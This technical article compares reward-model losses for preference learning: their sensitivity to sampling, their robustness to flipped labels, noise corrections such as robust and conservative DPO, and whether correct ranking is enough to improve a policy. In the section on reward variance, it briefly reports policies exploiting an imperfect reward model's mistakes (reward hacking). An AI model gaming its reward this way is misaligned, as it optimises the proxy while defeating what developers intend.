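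Clipping the rewards causes a different problem. The unhinged risk is linear in each reward, so its minimum is at the ends of the allowed range. A response with a positive Borda score gets the highest allowed reward, and one with a negative score gets the lowest. In the three-response example, C gets the minimum and A and B both get the maximum, so they tie, as they do under the hinge loss.

This may explain a result from Nishimori and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, in which larger digits had higher true rewards. They clipped each reward to between -20 and 20. Exactly minimizing the unhinged loss would give the digits 5 to 9 a reward of 20, because their Borda scores are positive, and the digits 0 to 4 a reward of -20, because theirs are negative. If all digits are equally common, 25 of the 45 pairs of different digits contain one from each group. The model would order those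 pairs correctly and tie on the other 20 pairs. Counting half the ties as correct gives an accuracy of 77.8%, close to the 77.7% measured without label noise. The paper doesn't report the fitted rewards, and the close match may be partly luck, since a real network also makes other mistakes.

### How sampling changes IPO and DPO

For the unhinged loss, the reward depends on which pairs raters compare. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study the same dependence for IPO, which uses the squared loss, and DPO, which uses the logistic loss. They consider one prompt and draw both responses in each pair independently from a single distribution that may favour some responses over others.

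Apart from scale and an added constant, IPO's reward for a response is its average chance of beating a sampled response. This is a Borda score that weights each opponent by how often it appears. Unlike the unhinged score above, it doesn't rise just because a response appears in more comparisons, but it still depends on the opponents.

Chen and colleagues prove that for any fixed sampling distribution, there are preferences for which IPO fails to rank the best response first, even if that response beats every other one head to head. In their example, three responses are sampled equally. A beats each of the others 58.3% of the time, and B beats C 91.7% of the time. If a response's chance against itself counts as one half, A's average win probability is 0.556 and B's is 0.611, so IPO ranks B first.

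DPO also ranks B first. Chen and colleagues show that at the DPO solution, each response's average win probability under the fitted Bradley-Terry model equals its actual average. Responses with higher rewards have higher fitted averages, so DPO and IPO order the responses identically under this kind of sampling. The sigmoid and ramp losses use only the majority's choice on each pair, and they rank A first. Ranking B first is a mistake if "best" means winning each head-to-head vote, but not if it means having the highest average win probability.

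The sampling distribution can substantially change IPO's ranking of responses. Chen and colleagues construct preferences without cycles where the best response can rank anywhere except last, depending on the distribution. They also show that if one response beats all others, sampling it often enough always puts it first. Every other response is then compared mostly with the winner and loses on average, while the winner is compared mostly with itself and draws. For some preferences without cycles, however, no sampling distribution makes IPO rank all the responses correctly.

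These reversals can't happen if preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that if a majority of raters prefers A to B and a majority prefers B to C, the majority preferring A to C is at least as large as either of those. The better of two responses then does at least as well as the other against every opponent, so no choice of opponents can put its average below the other's. Preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model are strongly transitive.

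The guarantee requires the two responses to face the same mix of opponents, which isn't guaranteed in real datasets. Suppose four responses fit a Bradley-Terry model with true rewards of 3.1 for A, 3 for B, 1.5 for D and 0 for C, and raters compare only A with C, B with D, and D with C. The squared loss fits a difference of 0.914 between A and C, and 0.635 for each of the other two pairs. This puts B 1.270 above C, and therefore above A. Adding a very small number of comparisons for the missing pairs wouldn't change this order. The logistic loss recovers the true differences and ranks A above B by 0.1. The sigmoid and ramp losses put both A and B above C but leave the order of A and B undetermined, because nobody compared the two directly and no chain of majority wins connects them.

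Preference datasets often leave some pairs of responses uncompared. UltraFeedback Binarized, one of the two datasets that Nishimori and colleagues used for language models, starts with four responses per prompt but keeps only one pair. The network must rank uncompared responses using what it learned from other prompts, and a theorem that treats each reward as a free variable doesn't guarantee that this ranking will be correct.

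Sampling can change the gaps even when it can't change the order. When the true gaps are again 2 and 2, the squared loss with equal sampling gives 0.575 for both. If 60% of the sampled responses are A, 30% are B and 10% are C, the gaps become 0.71 and 0.43. The best response's lead grows, although the raters' preferences haven't changed. Chen and colleagues prove that shifting sampling toward better responses widens the gap between two responses if the better one's advantage is concentrated against strong opponents. They show that this holds among the leading responses when many others are much weaker and the leaders aren't too close together.

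DPO's solution is independent of the sampling distribution if and only if the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If they do, the true rewards minimise the risk on every pair, so the weights on the pairs don't matter. For the converse, suppose nearly all the sampled responses are A or B. DPO must then fit that pair's probability almost exactly. If the rewards stay the same whichever pair dominates the sample, they must fit every pair, so the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. When the model is only an approximation, collecting more labels from the same distribution doesn't remove the effect of sampling.

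Chen and colleagues also study training in rounds, where the latest policy generates some of the responses for the next round and so changes the sampling distribution. Depending on the settings, the policy can oscillate if preferences contain a cycle, or put almost all its probability on the best response if preferences are strongly transitive. They observed both effects in simulations of IPO with sets of four responses from the HelpSteer dataset. These included 118 sets with cyclic preferences and 4,924 with strongly transitive ones. Chen and colleagues calculated the preferences from ratings of separate qualities, choosing a quality at random for each pair, so the counts don't show how often cycles occur when people compare responses directly.

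## What do flipped preference labels do to each loss?

Some labels don't record what the rater preferred, for example because the rater misread a response, pressed the wrong button or answered without reading. Under symmetric label noise, every label flips with the same probability e, below one half, regardless of the pair or the label.

Flips are different from honest disagreement. If p = 0.8, a fifth of raters really do prefer a2, and the flips come on top of that. A noisy label favours a1 if the rater prefers a1 and the label survives, or if the rater prefers a2 and the label flips. The noisy probability is therefore

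(1 - e)p + e(1 - p) = (1 - 2e)p + e.

### The noise identity

A pair's label is correct with probability 1 - e and reversed with probability e, so its noisy conditional risk is

(1 - e)[p l(d) + (1 - p) l(-d)] + e[p l(-d) + (1 - p) l(d)].

The first bracket is the clean conditional risk C(d). The two brackets add up to l(d) + l(-d), so the second one equals l(d) + l(-d) - C(d). Substituting this gives

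noisy C(d) = (1 - 2e) C(d) + e[l(d) + l(-d)].

For a symmetric loss, l(d) + l(-d) is the constant K. Averaging over all pairs then gives

noisy risk = (1 - 2e) × clean risk + eK.

Since 1 - 2e is positive, a reward model with lower clean risk than another also has lower noisy risk. This holds for any set of reward models, from a linear layer to a full network, and the developer doesn't need to know e. Van Rooyen and colleagues also prove a converse, that a loss must be symmetric if it keeps the order of all scoring functions, including those that draw their scores at random, at every noise rate and on every distribution.

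The reward models keep the same order by risk, but the differences between their risks shrink. Suppose two reward models have clean sigmoid risks of 0.20 and 0.25. With e = 0.3, their noisy risks are 0.38 and 0.40. The random error in each estimated risk doesn't shrink with the gap, so telling the models apart takes roughly six times as many labels as it would with clean labels, and roughly 25 times as many at e = 0.4.

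For the logistic, squared and exponential losses, l(d) + l(-d) is lowest at d = 0 and grows as d moves away from zero in either direction. For the hinge loss, the sum is constant between d = -1 and d = 1 and grows outside that range. Flipped labels therefore add a penalty on large reward differences, whichever response has the higher reward.

With the squared loss, this penalty usually does no harm to the ranking. The noisy conditional risk is

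d^2 + 1 - 2(1 - 2e)(2p - 1)d,

and replacing d by (1 - 2e)d' gives the clean problem again, apart from a constant and a positive factor. The best noisy rewards are thus the best clean rewards multiplied by 1 - 2e. The argument works for any reward model whose rewards can all be multiplied by the same number, which includes any network with an unrestricted linear final layer. (Manwani and Sastry proved the linear case in 2013.) It doesn't automatically cover a policy trained with IPO, because a language model may be unable to multiply all its log-ratios by 0.4.

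### What the scores become

On a single pair where d can take any value, a CPE loss recovers the noisy probability instead of p. With p = 0.8 and e = 0.3, the noisy probability is 0.62.

| Loss | Best d on clean labels | Best d with 30% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.386 | 0.490 |
| Exponential | 0.693 | 0.245 |
| Squared | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |
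| Ramp | Any value of at least 1 | Any value of at least 1 |
| Unhinged, scores between -B and B | B | B |

The losses whose best score doesn't change are those that never recorded p in the first place.

This is also what Reid and Williamson prove in their theorem that convex proper losses aren't robust. They call a loss robust at p if some score minimises both the clean and the noisy conditional risk. A strictly proper loss has a single minimiser, the probability itself, and noise moves that probability unless p is exactly one half, an exception their wording misses. So the theorem concerns the estimated probability, not which response ranks higher. Reid and Williamson point out that non-convex strictly proper losses fail in the same way, so convexity isn't the cause.

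The shift matters when a developer uses the probabilities. At e = 0.3, the noisy probabilities all lie between 0.3 and 0.7, so a model that sends a pair to a human reviewer unless one response has more than a 70% chance of winning would send every pair, even those on which all raters agree.

If e is known, the developer can recover p as (noisy probability - e) / (1 - 2e), which turns 0.62 back into 0.8. But this correction magnifies errors, so at e = 0.3, an error of 2 percentage points in the noisy probability becomes an error of 5 points in p.

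The noisy probability rises with p and equals one half exactly when p does. Flips therefore never change which response the majority prefers, or which of two pairs has the larger majority. Van Rooyen and colleagues conclude that every classification-calibrated loss is robust in its choice of winner if the model can give each input any score. Flips harm the ranking when the model lacks this flexibility or the training set is too small to show the majority.

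### Noisy Bradley-Terry data

Every reward model is restricted in this way. The restriction does not hurt the logistic loss on clean Bradley-Terry data, because the log-odds add up across pairs, but they no longer do so when labels are flipped.

In the earlier example of three responses with true rewards 2 apart, flips at e = 0.3 lower the better response's share from 88.1% to 65.2% in each neighbouring pair and from 98.2% to 69.3% in the outer pair. The log-odds of these noisy shares are 0.629 and 0.813. Rewards could fit all three pairs only if the outer value were twice the neighbouring one, but it is only 1.3 times as large because noise compresses strong preferences more than weak ones. If raters compare the pairs equally often, the logistic loss gives a gap of 0.487 between neighbours. Correcting for the noise afterwards doesn't repair the fit, since it turns the outer pair's fitted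 probability of 0.726 into 1.06, which is too large to be a probability.

The order is still right in that example, but it can be wrong when raters compare only some pairs. The four responses from earlier have true rewards of 3.1 for A, 3 for B, 1.5 for D and 0 for C, and raters compare only A with C, B with D, and D with C. On clean labels, the logistic loss puts A above B by 0.1. If 1% of labels flip, it puts A 2.898 above C, but it puts B 1.458 above D and D 1.458 above C, so B is 2.916 above C and ahead of A. With 10% flips, B leads A by 0.38. The order changes because flips shrink the large gap between A and C by more than they shrink the two smaller gaps combined.

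### Four pairs that defeat the logistic loss

The best-known result on this subject comes from research on boosting, which builds an accurate classifier by adding up many simple ones. *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2009) covers losses that are convex, never increase, have a continuous slope that is negative at zero, and approach zero for large margins. Of the seven losses, only the logistic and exponential meet all these conditions. For any such loss and any noise rate above zero, there is a dataset that a linear model can classify perfectly, but on which the model with the lowest noisy risk gets half of the clean labels wrong.

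The dataset has only four examples, which translate directly into preference pairs. Let the reward be w1 times one feature of the response plus w2 times another. Every rater agrees about every pair, and the feature differences between the better and the worse response are

- (1, 0) for the first pair,
- (γ, 5γ) for the second pair,
- (γ, -γ) for the third and fourth pairs,

where γ is a small positive number. Setting w1 = 1 and w2 = 0 orders all four correctly.

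With γ = 0.02 and 10% of the labels flipped, the margin of the first pair is w1, and the penalty on large differences stops w1 at about 2.45. The first feature then adds only 0.05 to each of the other margins, so those margins depend mostly on the second feature. That feature is five times as large in the second pair as in the third or fourth, with the opposite sign. Raising w2 therefore reduces the total loss even though it lowers the margins of the third and fourth pairs. The logistic loss is lowest at w2 = 9.27, where the margins are 2.45, 0.98, -0.14 and -0.14.

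On clean labels, nothing limits w1, so the weights keep growing and all four pairs end up in the right order. Minimising the risk over both weights gives the following results for the seven losses.

| Loss | Pairs in the right order, clean | Pairs in the right order, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 4 | 2 |
| Exponential | 4 | 2 |
| Hinge | 4 | 2 |
| Squared | 2 | 2 |
| Sigmoid | 4 | 4 |
| Ramp | 4 | 4 |
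| Unhinged, weights of limited length | 4 | 4 |

The hinge loss fails here, although its kink puts it outside the theorem. Reid and Williamson describe it as covered, but Long and Servedio's later list excludes it. The squared loss is robust only in the narrow sense that noise changes nothing, since it orders two of the pairs wrongly even on clean labels.

The construction is a worst case. For the logistic loss, it works only if γ is below about 0.057 with 10% flips, or below about 0.0085 with 1% flips. Milder noise does damage only if some pairs have much smaller feature differences than others.

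*A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) points out that, of the two losses the theorem covers, the logistic loss is much less affected by a few wrong labels because it doesn't grow exponentially for large negative margins. The paper's own remedy is a non-convex loss.

### Why the unhinged loss escapes

The unhinged loss is convex but has no lower bound, so the theorem doesn't apply. Increasing the margin on the first pair always lowers its loss, and van Rooyen and colleagues explain that this gain offsets the penalty from the flipped copies of the same pair. If the length of the weights is limited, the solution points along the average feature difference. Flipped labels only multiply this average by 1 - 2e. In the four-pair dataset, its direction is (1 + 3γ, 3γ), which orders every pair correctly for any γ.

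Robustness in this sense guarantees only that noise makes the result no worse. Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, replied with a dataset on which the result is bad even without noise. In one version, a quarter of the pairs have a feature difference of (1, 0), a quarter have (0.05, 0.999), and half have (0.05, -0.1). The first feature alone again orders every pair correctly. Using the average difference, about (0.288, 0.200), as the weights gives the last group a margin of -0.006. The unhinged loss therefore misorders half of the pairs even with no flipped labels, because it rewards widening an already safe margin as much as correcting a mistake. Long and Servedio add that the loss has performed reasonably on natural data.

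### Is the loss or the model to blame?

Proper losses should recover the noisy probability, which is 1 - e for every pair in the four-pair dataset and so points to the right winner. Yet the linear model that minimises them does no better than chance. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) start from this apparent paradox in *What killed the Convex Booster?* and show that the failure extends to proper losses that treat the two labels differently. They then keep the losses and replace the linear model. Their boosting algorithm can build several kinds of model, including decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. With either of these, it reaches the best possible predictions on the same data at any noise rate below one half, provided the loss treats both labels alike. A tree needs only one step, because its root predicts 1 - e for every pair.

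In the published version, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) attribute the failure to linear models, not to the loss or the algorithm. The 2022 version is more careful and warns against blaming the model alone, since the failure requires the loss, the algorithm and the model together.

The more careful reading suits reward models better. A reward model can't copy the tree's solution, because always predicting that the first response wins can't be written as a difference of two rewards. It can use a richer reward function instead. If the reward of each of the eight responses in the four pairs can be set independently, the logistic loss orders every pair correctly. This doesn't help in the example with A, B, C and D, where the rewards are already independent and flipping 1% of labels still reverses the order of A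 and B. A larger network doesn't help there either, because the restriction comes from representing preferences as differences in reward.

Van Rooyen and colleagues note that more flexible models also need more data. With one label per pair, a network that can fit every pair separately will fit the flipped labels too. Symmetric losses don't prevent this. The noise identity holds on average over possible labels, but on a fixed dataset the sigmoid loss, like the logistic, is lowest when the model agrees with every training label. The sigmoid and ramp losses have weak gradients on badly misordered pairs, which may still limit memorising in practice, but the identity doesn't guarantee it. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite data.

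### When the two labels flip at different rates

In real data, one label may be flipped more often than the other. Nishimori and colleagues let a label of +1 flip with probability e1 and a label of -1 flip with probability e2, both below one half. They claim that for reward models this is equivalent to symmetric noise at the average rate, which is the share of +1 labels times e1 plus the share of -1 labels times e2. If so, symmetric losses are also robust to unequal flip rates.

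Their argument starts from the fact that the order in which a pair is listed doesn't affect its margin. Swapping each pair with probability one half therefore leaves the risk unchanged. After the swaps, +1 and -1 labels are equally common and have the same average flip rate.

The argument is sound if the responses were originally presented in random order. Suppose raters sometimes choose the response on the left by default. If each pair appears in both orders equally often, this bias helps each response half the time. The noisy probability that a1 wins is then (1 - 2e)p + e, where e is the average of e1 and e2, so the noise is exactly symmetric.

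If the order is fixed, the conclusion can fail. The following counterexample isn't in the literature. Suppose one pair always appears as (a1, a2), with p = 0.4, so that most raters prefer a2. Labels of +1 never flip, and labels of -1 flip 40% of the time. The noisy probability that a1 wins is

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64,

so the majority has reversed. The lemma gives an equivalent flip rate of 0.24, at which the noisy probability would be about 0.45 and a2 would still win. Swapping the pair at random doesn't help, because the label travels with it and a1 still wins 64% of the time. All seven losses would learn the wrong order.

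The proof fails because the swaps equalise the flip rates only on average, and symmetric noise requires equal rates within each pair. After the swaps, labels of +1 and -1 are equally likely to be wrong across the whole dataset. But within this pair, a vote for a1 is never wrong and a vote for a2 often flips, whichever order the responses are listed in.

For a pair in fixed order, a1 ranks first when p exceeds (1/2 - e2) / (1 - e1 - e2). With the rates above, this threshold is 1/6 instead of 1/2. Unanimous pairs keep their ranking because fewer than half of their labels flip.

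The distinction matters for the case Nishimori and colleagues use as motivation, a rater who favours GPT-4's responses over an older model's regardless of quality. This bias depends on which model wrote the response, not on where it is displayed, so shuffling the display order doesn't average it out. If a1 is GPT-4's response and the rater picks it in 40% of the cases where the other response is better, we get the counterexample again. Nishimori and colleagues flipped all labels at equal rates in their experiments, so the experiments don't test the lemma.

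### Noise that depends on the pair

Raters probably make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Nishimori and colleagues expect more errors when the two responses are similar, but they leave noise that varies between pairs to future work.

Suppose each pair has its own flip rate e, the same for both labels and always below one half, so that flips don't change the majority label on any pair. For a symmetric loss, each pair's conditional risk shrinks by a factor of 1 - 2e, so the noisy risk is a reweighted version of the clean risk in which pairs with higher flip rates count less. If one set of rewards minimises the conditional risk on every pair at once, it also minimises the noisy risk, whatever the weights. The ramp loss therefore still gives the right order if raters compare every pair, the majorities contain no cycle and the rewards have enough range.

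The unhinged loss doesn't have this protection. In the earlier three-response example, where 55% of raters prefer A to B, the Borda scores on clean labels are 0.488 for A and 0.2 for B. If 40% of the labels on A against C flip and all other labels are correct, A's score falls to 0.178, below B's. The logistic and squared losses also wrongly rank B above A, because with equal numbers of comparisons they order responses by the same averages. If the flips instead fall on the close pair, A against B, as Nishimori and colleagues would expect, A stays ahead with 0.408 against 0.28.

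Labels alone often can't separate this kind of noise from disagreement. If raters' labels split 62 to 38, their opinions may split the same way, or their opinions may split 80 to 20 and they make mistakes 30% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model can also describe raters who all agree on the better response but err more often when the rewards are close.

### Ways to keep the logistic loss

A developer who wants probabilities can keep the logistic loss and account for the flips explicitly. The methods differ in how they use e.

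Natarajan and colleagues proposed a corrected loss in 2013:

[(1 - e) l(z) - e l(-z)] / (1 - 2e).

The corrected loss, averaged over the random flip, equals the original loss on the clean label. This average is (1 - e) times the corrected loss at z plus e times the corrected loss at -z. The l(-z) terms cancel, and the factor left on l(z) is ((1 - e)^2 - e^2) / (1 - 2e), which is 1. The corrected risk on noisy labels therefore equals the clean risk for every reward model. Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced in 2024, applies this correction to DPO.

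For the logistic loss, l(-z) = l(z) + z, so the corrected loss simplifies to

log(1 + exp(-z)) - ez / (1 - 2e).

The corrected logistic loss is the logistic loss plus a multiple of the unhinged loss, up to a constant, and it is still convex. The squared loss also stays convex under the correction, but the hinge and exponential losses don't. For a symmetric loss, the correction only rescales the loss and adds a constant, which again shows that symmetric losses don't need it.

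The corrected logistic loss has no lower bound, which is a problem when each pair has few labels. At e = 0.3, if a1 wins 8 of 10 noisy labels, the implied clean probability is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, and the loss keeps falling as d goes to infinity. With one label per pair, this happens on every pair the model can fit separately, so training needs a penalty or early stopping.

Label smoothing looks similar but does the opposite. It trains on

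(1 - e) l(z) + e l(-z),

which for the logistic loss is log(1 + exp(-z)) + ez. Mitchell's conservative DPO, from 2023, uses this form. The added term pulls large margins back, and for a pair with one label the loss is lowest at z = log((1 - e)/e), or 0.847 for e = 0.3. This prevents the infinite rewards that the logistic loss assigns to apparently unanimous pairs. But it doesn't undo the flips. Reid and Williamson show that a loss on noisy labels has the same conditional risk as its smoothed version on clean ones, so smoothing noisy labels amounts to adding the noise a second time. A clean probability of 0.8 becomes 0.62 after the flips and 0.548 after the smoothing.

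(Nishimori and colleagues print both formulas differently. Their conservative DPO puts the larger weight on the rejected response, which must be a misprint, since on clean data the method performed about as well as DPO. Their robust DPO has a plus sign between the two terms, which would make it a rescaled form of label smoothing.)

The remaining method is older than DPO. Christiano and colleagues trained reward models in 2017 on people's comparisons of short video clips, and assumed that 10% of answers were random. A random answer is wrong half the time, so this corresponds to e = 0.05. Their correction goes inside the logarithm:

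-log((1 - 2e) s(z) + e),

where s is the logistic function. This is the maximum-likelihood loss for Bradley-Terry preferences with flips. It is lowest when the predicted noisy probability matches the observed one, so the fitted rewards are the true ones on every pair at once, including in the example with A, B, C and D. Its value never exceeds -log(e), so it isn't convex, and a badly misordered pair has limited influence.

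The table compares the methods at e = 0.3, for a pair with p = 0.8 and free scores.

| Training loss | Fitted d | Slope at z = -5 | Slope at z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, no change | 0.490 | -0.993 | -0.007 |
| Corrected (robust DPO) | 1.386 | -1.743 | -0.757 |
| Smoothed (conservative DPO) | 0.193 | -0.693 | 0.293 |
| Random-answer term | 1.386 | -0.009 | -0.004 |

The corrected loss and the random-answer term both recover the true difference, but they differ when the model's prediction strongly disagrees with a label. Such a label produces a larger gradient under the corrected loss than under the plain logistic loss, and other labels are needed to offset it. With the random-answer term, the label's gradient is close to zero.

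Both need an accurate e. If the true rate is 0.3 and the developer assumes 0.2, the estimate of p is 0.7 instead of 0.8. If the developer assumes 0.4, the estimate would have to be 1.1, which is impossible for a probability, so the fitted difference grows without limit. Label smoothing is less sensitive to errors in e, because its e works as a tuning parameter, and on a single pair any value below one half still gives the right response the higher reward. Symmetric losses don't use e, but the noise identity requires it to be the same for every pair.

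Repeated labels on the same pair don't reveal e, because they estimate only the noisy probability. A developer can instead include pairs with a clear right answer and count how often raters get them wrong. That gives the error rate on easy pairs, which may be lower than the rate on close pairs.

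## Is the right order of responses enough to train a policy?

The sigmoid and ramp losses can put responses in the right order without determining the sizes of the rewards. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to order responses correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward is sufficient. Nishimori and colleagues support this view by proving that if the learned reward is rank-preserving, the best policy for the RLHF objective has a higher expected true reward than the reference policy.

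### The policy improvement theorem

The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by

w(a) = exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the new probabilities sum to 1. The average of w over the reference policy's responses is therefore 1. If R is the true reward, its expected value under the new policy is the reference policy's average of R times w. Subtracting the reference policy's own average of R gives

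gain in true reward = Cov(R, w),

the covariance of R and w under the reference policy. This covariance equals half the average of (R - R')(w - w') over two independent draws from the reference policy. Since w increases with r, and r orders the responses as R does, the product is positive whenever the two draws have different true rewards, and zero otherwise. So the gain is positive.

The theorem assumes a finite number of responses, at least two of which have different true rewards. It also assumes that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, and that training finds the exact optimum, which no real training run does. A language model technically gives every possible response a positive probability, but most are too unlikely ever to appear in training.

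(Nishimori and colleagues use the covariance argument for methods like DPO. For RLHF they sort the responses into groups with equal true rewards, and one step claims that the better of any two unequal responses gains probability. The middle response in the example below loses probability, so that step is wrong, but the covariance argument proves the theorem anyway.)

The same argument holds when the learned reward has ties, which the hinge loss can produce. The gain is still positive if the learned reward reverses no pair and assigns different values to at least one pair whose true rewards differ.

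### How little the theorem promises

A small calculation, which isn't in the paper, shows how large or small the gain can be. It uses three responses with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a uniform reference policy and β = 1. The table gives the result of exact policy training on several sets of learned rewards, each listed in the same order as the true rewards.

| Learned rewards | Expected true reward | KL divergence | True reward minus KL |
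|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 1.575 | 0.266 | 1.309 |
| 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 1.007 | Below 0.001 | 1.007 |
| 20, 10, 0 | 2.000 | 1.098 | 0.902 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 1.421 | 0.266 | 1.154 |

The rewards of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 are in the right order, but training on them gives only about 1% of the improvement that training on the true rewards does. The rewards of 20, 10 and 0 put nearly all the probability on the best response. This satisfies the theorem, but the RLHF objective computed with the true reward (last column) falls below its value for the untrained reference policy. With three responses, the KL divergence can't exceed log 3, or about 1.1. If the best response had a reference probability of one in a million, a policy that always gave it would have a KL divergence of 13.8.

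The rewards in the final row put two responses in the wrong order, yet they still do much better than the tiny rewards in the correct order. Correct order is therefore enough for some improvement, but it isn't necessary and doesn't determine the size of the improvement.

### Where the scale comes from, and what β can repair

When the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, the logistic loss fixes the scale of the rewards and therefore the meaning of β. With β = 1, the best policy multiplies the ratio of two responses' probabilities by the odds that raters prefer the first to the second. If 80% of raters prefer the first, the ratio increases by a factor of 4.

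No finite gap minimizes the sigmoid loss, so the scale depends on when training stops. If training adjusts a single gap d directly in small steps, exp(d) eventually grows in proportion to the training time. Training ten times as long adds about 2.3 to the gap, which makes the policy's probability ratio ten times as large when β = 1. The scale also depends on the course of training under the ramp loss, but under the unhinged loss it depends on the penalty or limit on the rewards.

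A developer can correct for a scale factor shared by all the rewards by tuning β, because the best policy depends only on r/β. Rewards of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 give exactly the right policy with β = 0.01, as do 20, 10 and 0 with β = 10. Developers usually try several values of β anyway, so an arbitrary scale is a minor problem by itself.

No value of β corrects the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards. Suppose the learned rewards are 1.01, 1 and 0, again in the right order. Lowering β to 0.40 gives a KL divergence of 0.266, the same as training on the true rewards, but an expected true reward of 1.447 instead of 1.575. Most of the divergence comes from making the worst response less likely, and the other two responses get nearly equal probabilities.

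A single β also can't correct scales that differ between prompts. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and each has three responses with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The learned rewards are 0.5, 0.25 and 0 on one prompt and 8, 4 and 0 on the other. With β = 1, a policy trained on the learned rewards gets an average true reward of 1.573, almost the same as one trained on the true rewards, but its average KL divergence is 0.513, nearly twice as large. The policy barely changes on the first prompt and almost always gives the same response on the second. A reward gap of 1 has the same meaning on every prompt with the logistic loss, but with the sigmoid loss the gap also depends on how much of the training affected that prompt.

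Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training the policy, removes differences in reward scale between prompts. It samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) describes. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and rewards of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 both become 1.22, 0 and -1.22. But rewards of 1.01, 1 and 0 become 0.72, 0.70 and -1.41, so distortions in the relative sizes of the gaps remain. The division also discards real information, because a prompt whose responses barely differ in quality counts as much as one whose responses differ greatly. When the standard deviation is close to zero, the results become unstable.

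### Reward variance and the speed of training

Policy training usually stops long before it reaches the optimum in the theorem, so the speed of training matters. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that this speed depends on the reward variance, which is the variance of the learned reward over the policy's responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward, whether learned or true, by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(-1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start of training. Reducing V by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this lower bound tenfold.

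The gradient depends on differences between the rewards of responses that the policy is likely to produce, so it is close to zero when those rewards are nearly equal. Razin and colleagues also show that the higher derivatives are small in this case, which prevents the gradient from growing quickly.

Multiplying every reward by c multiplies the variance by c^2, so all reward models were put on the same scale before they were compared. The variance then mainly reflects the relative gaps between rewards. A reward model can order every response correctly but use most of its range to separate sensible answers from gibberish that the policy never writes. Such a model would have low variance on the responses the policy does write, so it would train the policy slowly.

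To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and used the reward model ArmoRM to represent the true reward. They fitted five reward models with the logistic loss, varying how many of the labelled pairs came from the policy's responses. On the policy's responses, the five models had accuracies between 59% and 66% and reward variances between 0.31 and 0.63. A sixth reward kept ArmoRM's ordering but compressed the gaps, so its accuracy was 100% and its variance was 0.11. Training with it raised the true reward considerably more slowly than training with less accurate models did. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and -0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses.

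These correlations come from a handful of rewards, including one designed to be accurate but slow, so the negative sign may not hold in general. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. Over longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and could fall, because the policy learned to exploit their mistakes (reward hacking). In another test with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own reward, but it was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise to match.

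Errors in the order of responses can even speed up training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) considers a policy with a separate logit for each response. Each logit grows at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. Suppose an excellent response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all the others have a reward of -1. The average reward is then -0.44, and the mediocre response's logit grows about 26 times as fast as the excellent one's, even though the excellent response has the larger advantage.

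The policy therefore concentrates on the mediocre response first, and Shang and colleagues prove that it can stay there arbitrarily long if the best response starts out unlikely enough. Wrongly giving the mediocre response a reward of -1 as well lets the policy move directly to the best response. Their analysis uses exact gradients, a single prompt and no KL penalty.

### Does accuracy predict the quality of the policy?

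Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, which measures only whether it puts responses in the right order. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy on its benchmark closely tracked how well a reward model chose among several sampled responses. Accuracy was a weaker guide to the results of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for policy training. PPO performance could drop sharply if the reward model and the policy came from different model families. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) likewise reports that a reward model with a higher score on the original RewardBench doesn't necessarily produce a better policy.

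Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even after they excluded errors that are harmless under their theory. *R-Align* (2026) found a similar correlation, 0.366, for reward models that write out their judgements. But the accuracies in that comparison all lay between 73% and 76%, and a relationship is hard to detect in such a narrow range.

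The choice of test pairs accounts for some of these weak results. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models and compared two benchmarks. Accuracy on one explained less than 10% of the variation in policy quality, while accuracy on the other explained more than 60%. Order can thus be informative if the benchmark resembles the task. In robotics, *RoboReward* (2026) found a strong relationship between policy performance and mean absolute error, which depends on the sizes of the rewards. Only Razin and colleagues' experiment with a compressed reward changed the gaps while holding the order fixed, and it is the clearest evidence that gaps matter.

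### Uses that need only the order

Best-of-n selection samples n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward. Only the order of the rewards affects the choice, so Sun and Shen's claim holds fully here. In the three-response example, best-of-2 gives an expected true reward of 1.444 whether the learned rewards are 2, 1 and 0 or 0.02, 0.01 and 0. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method.

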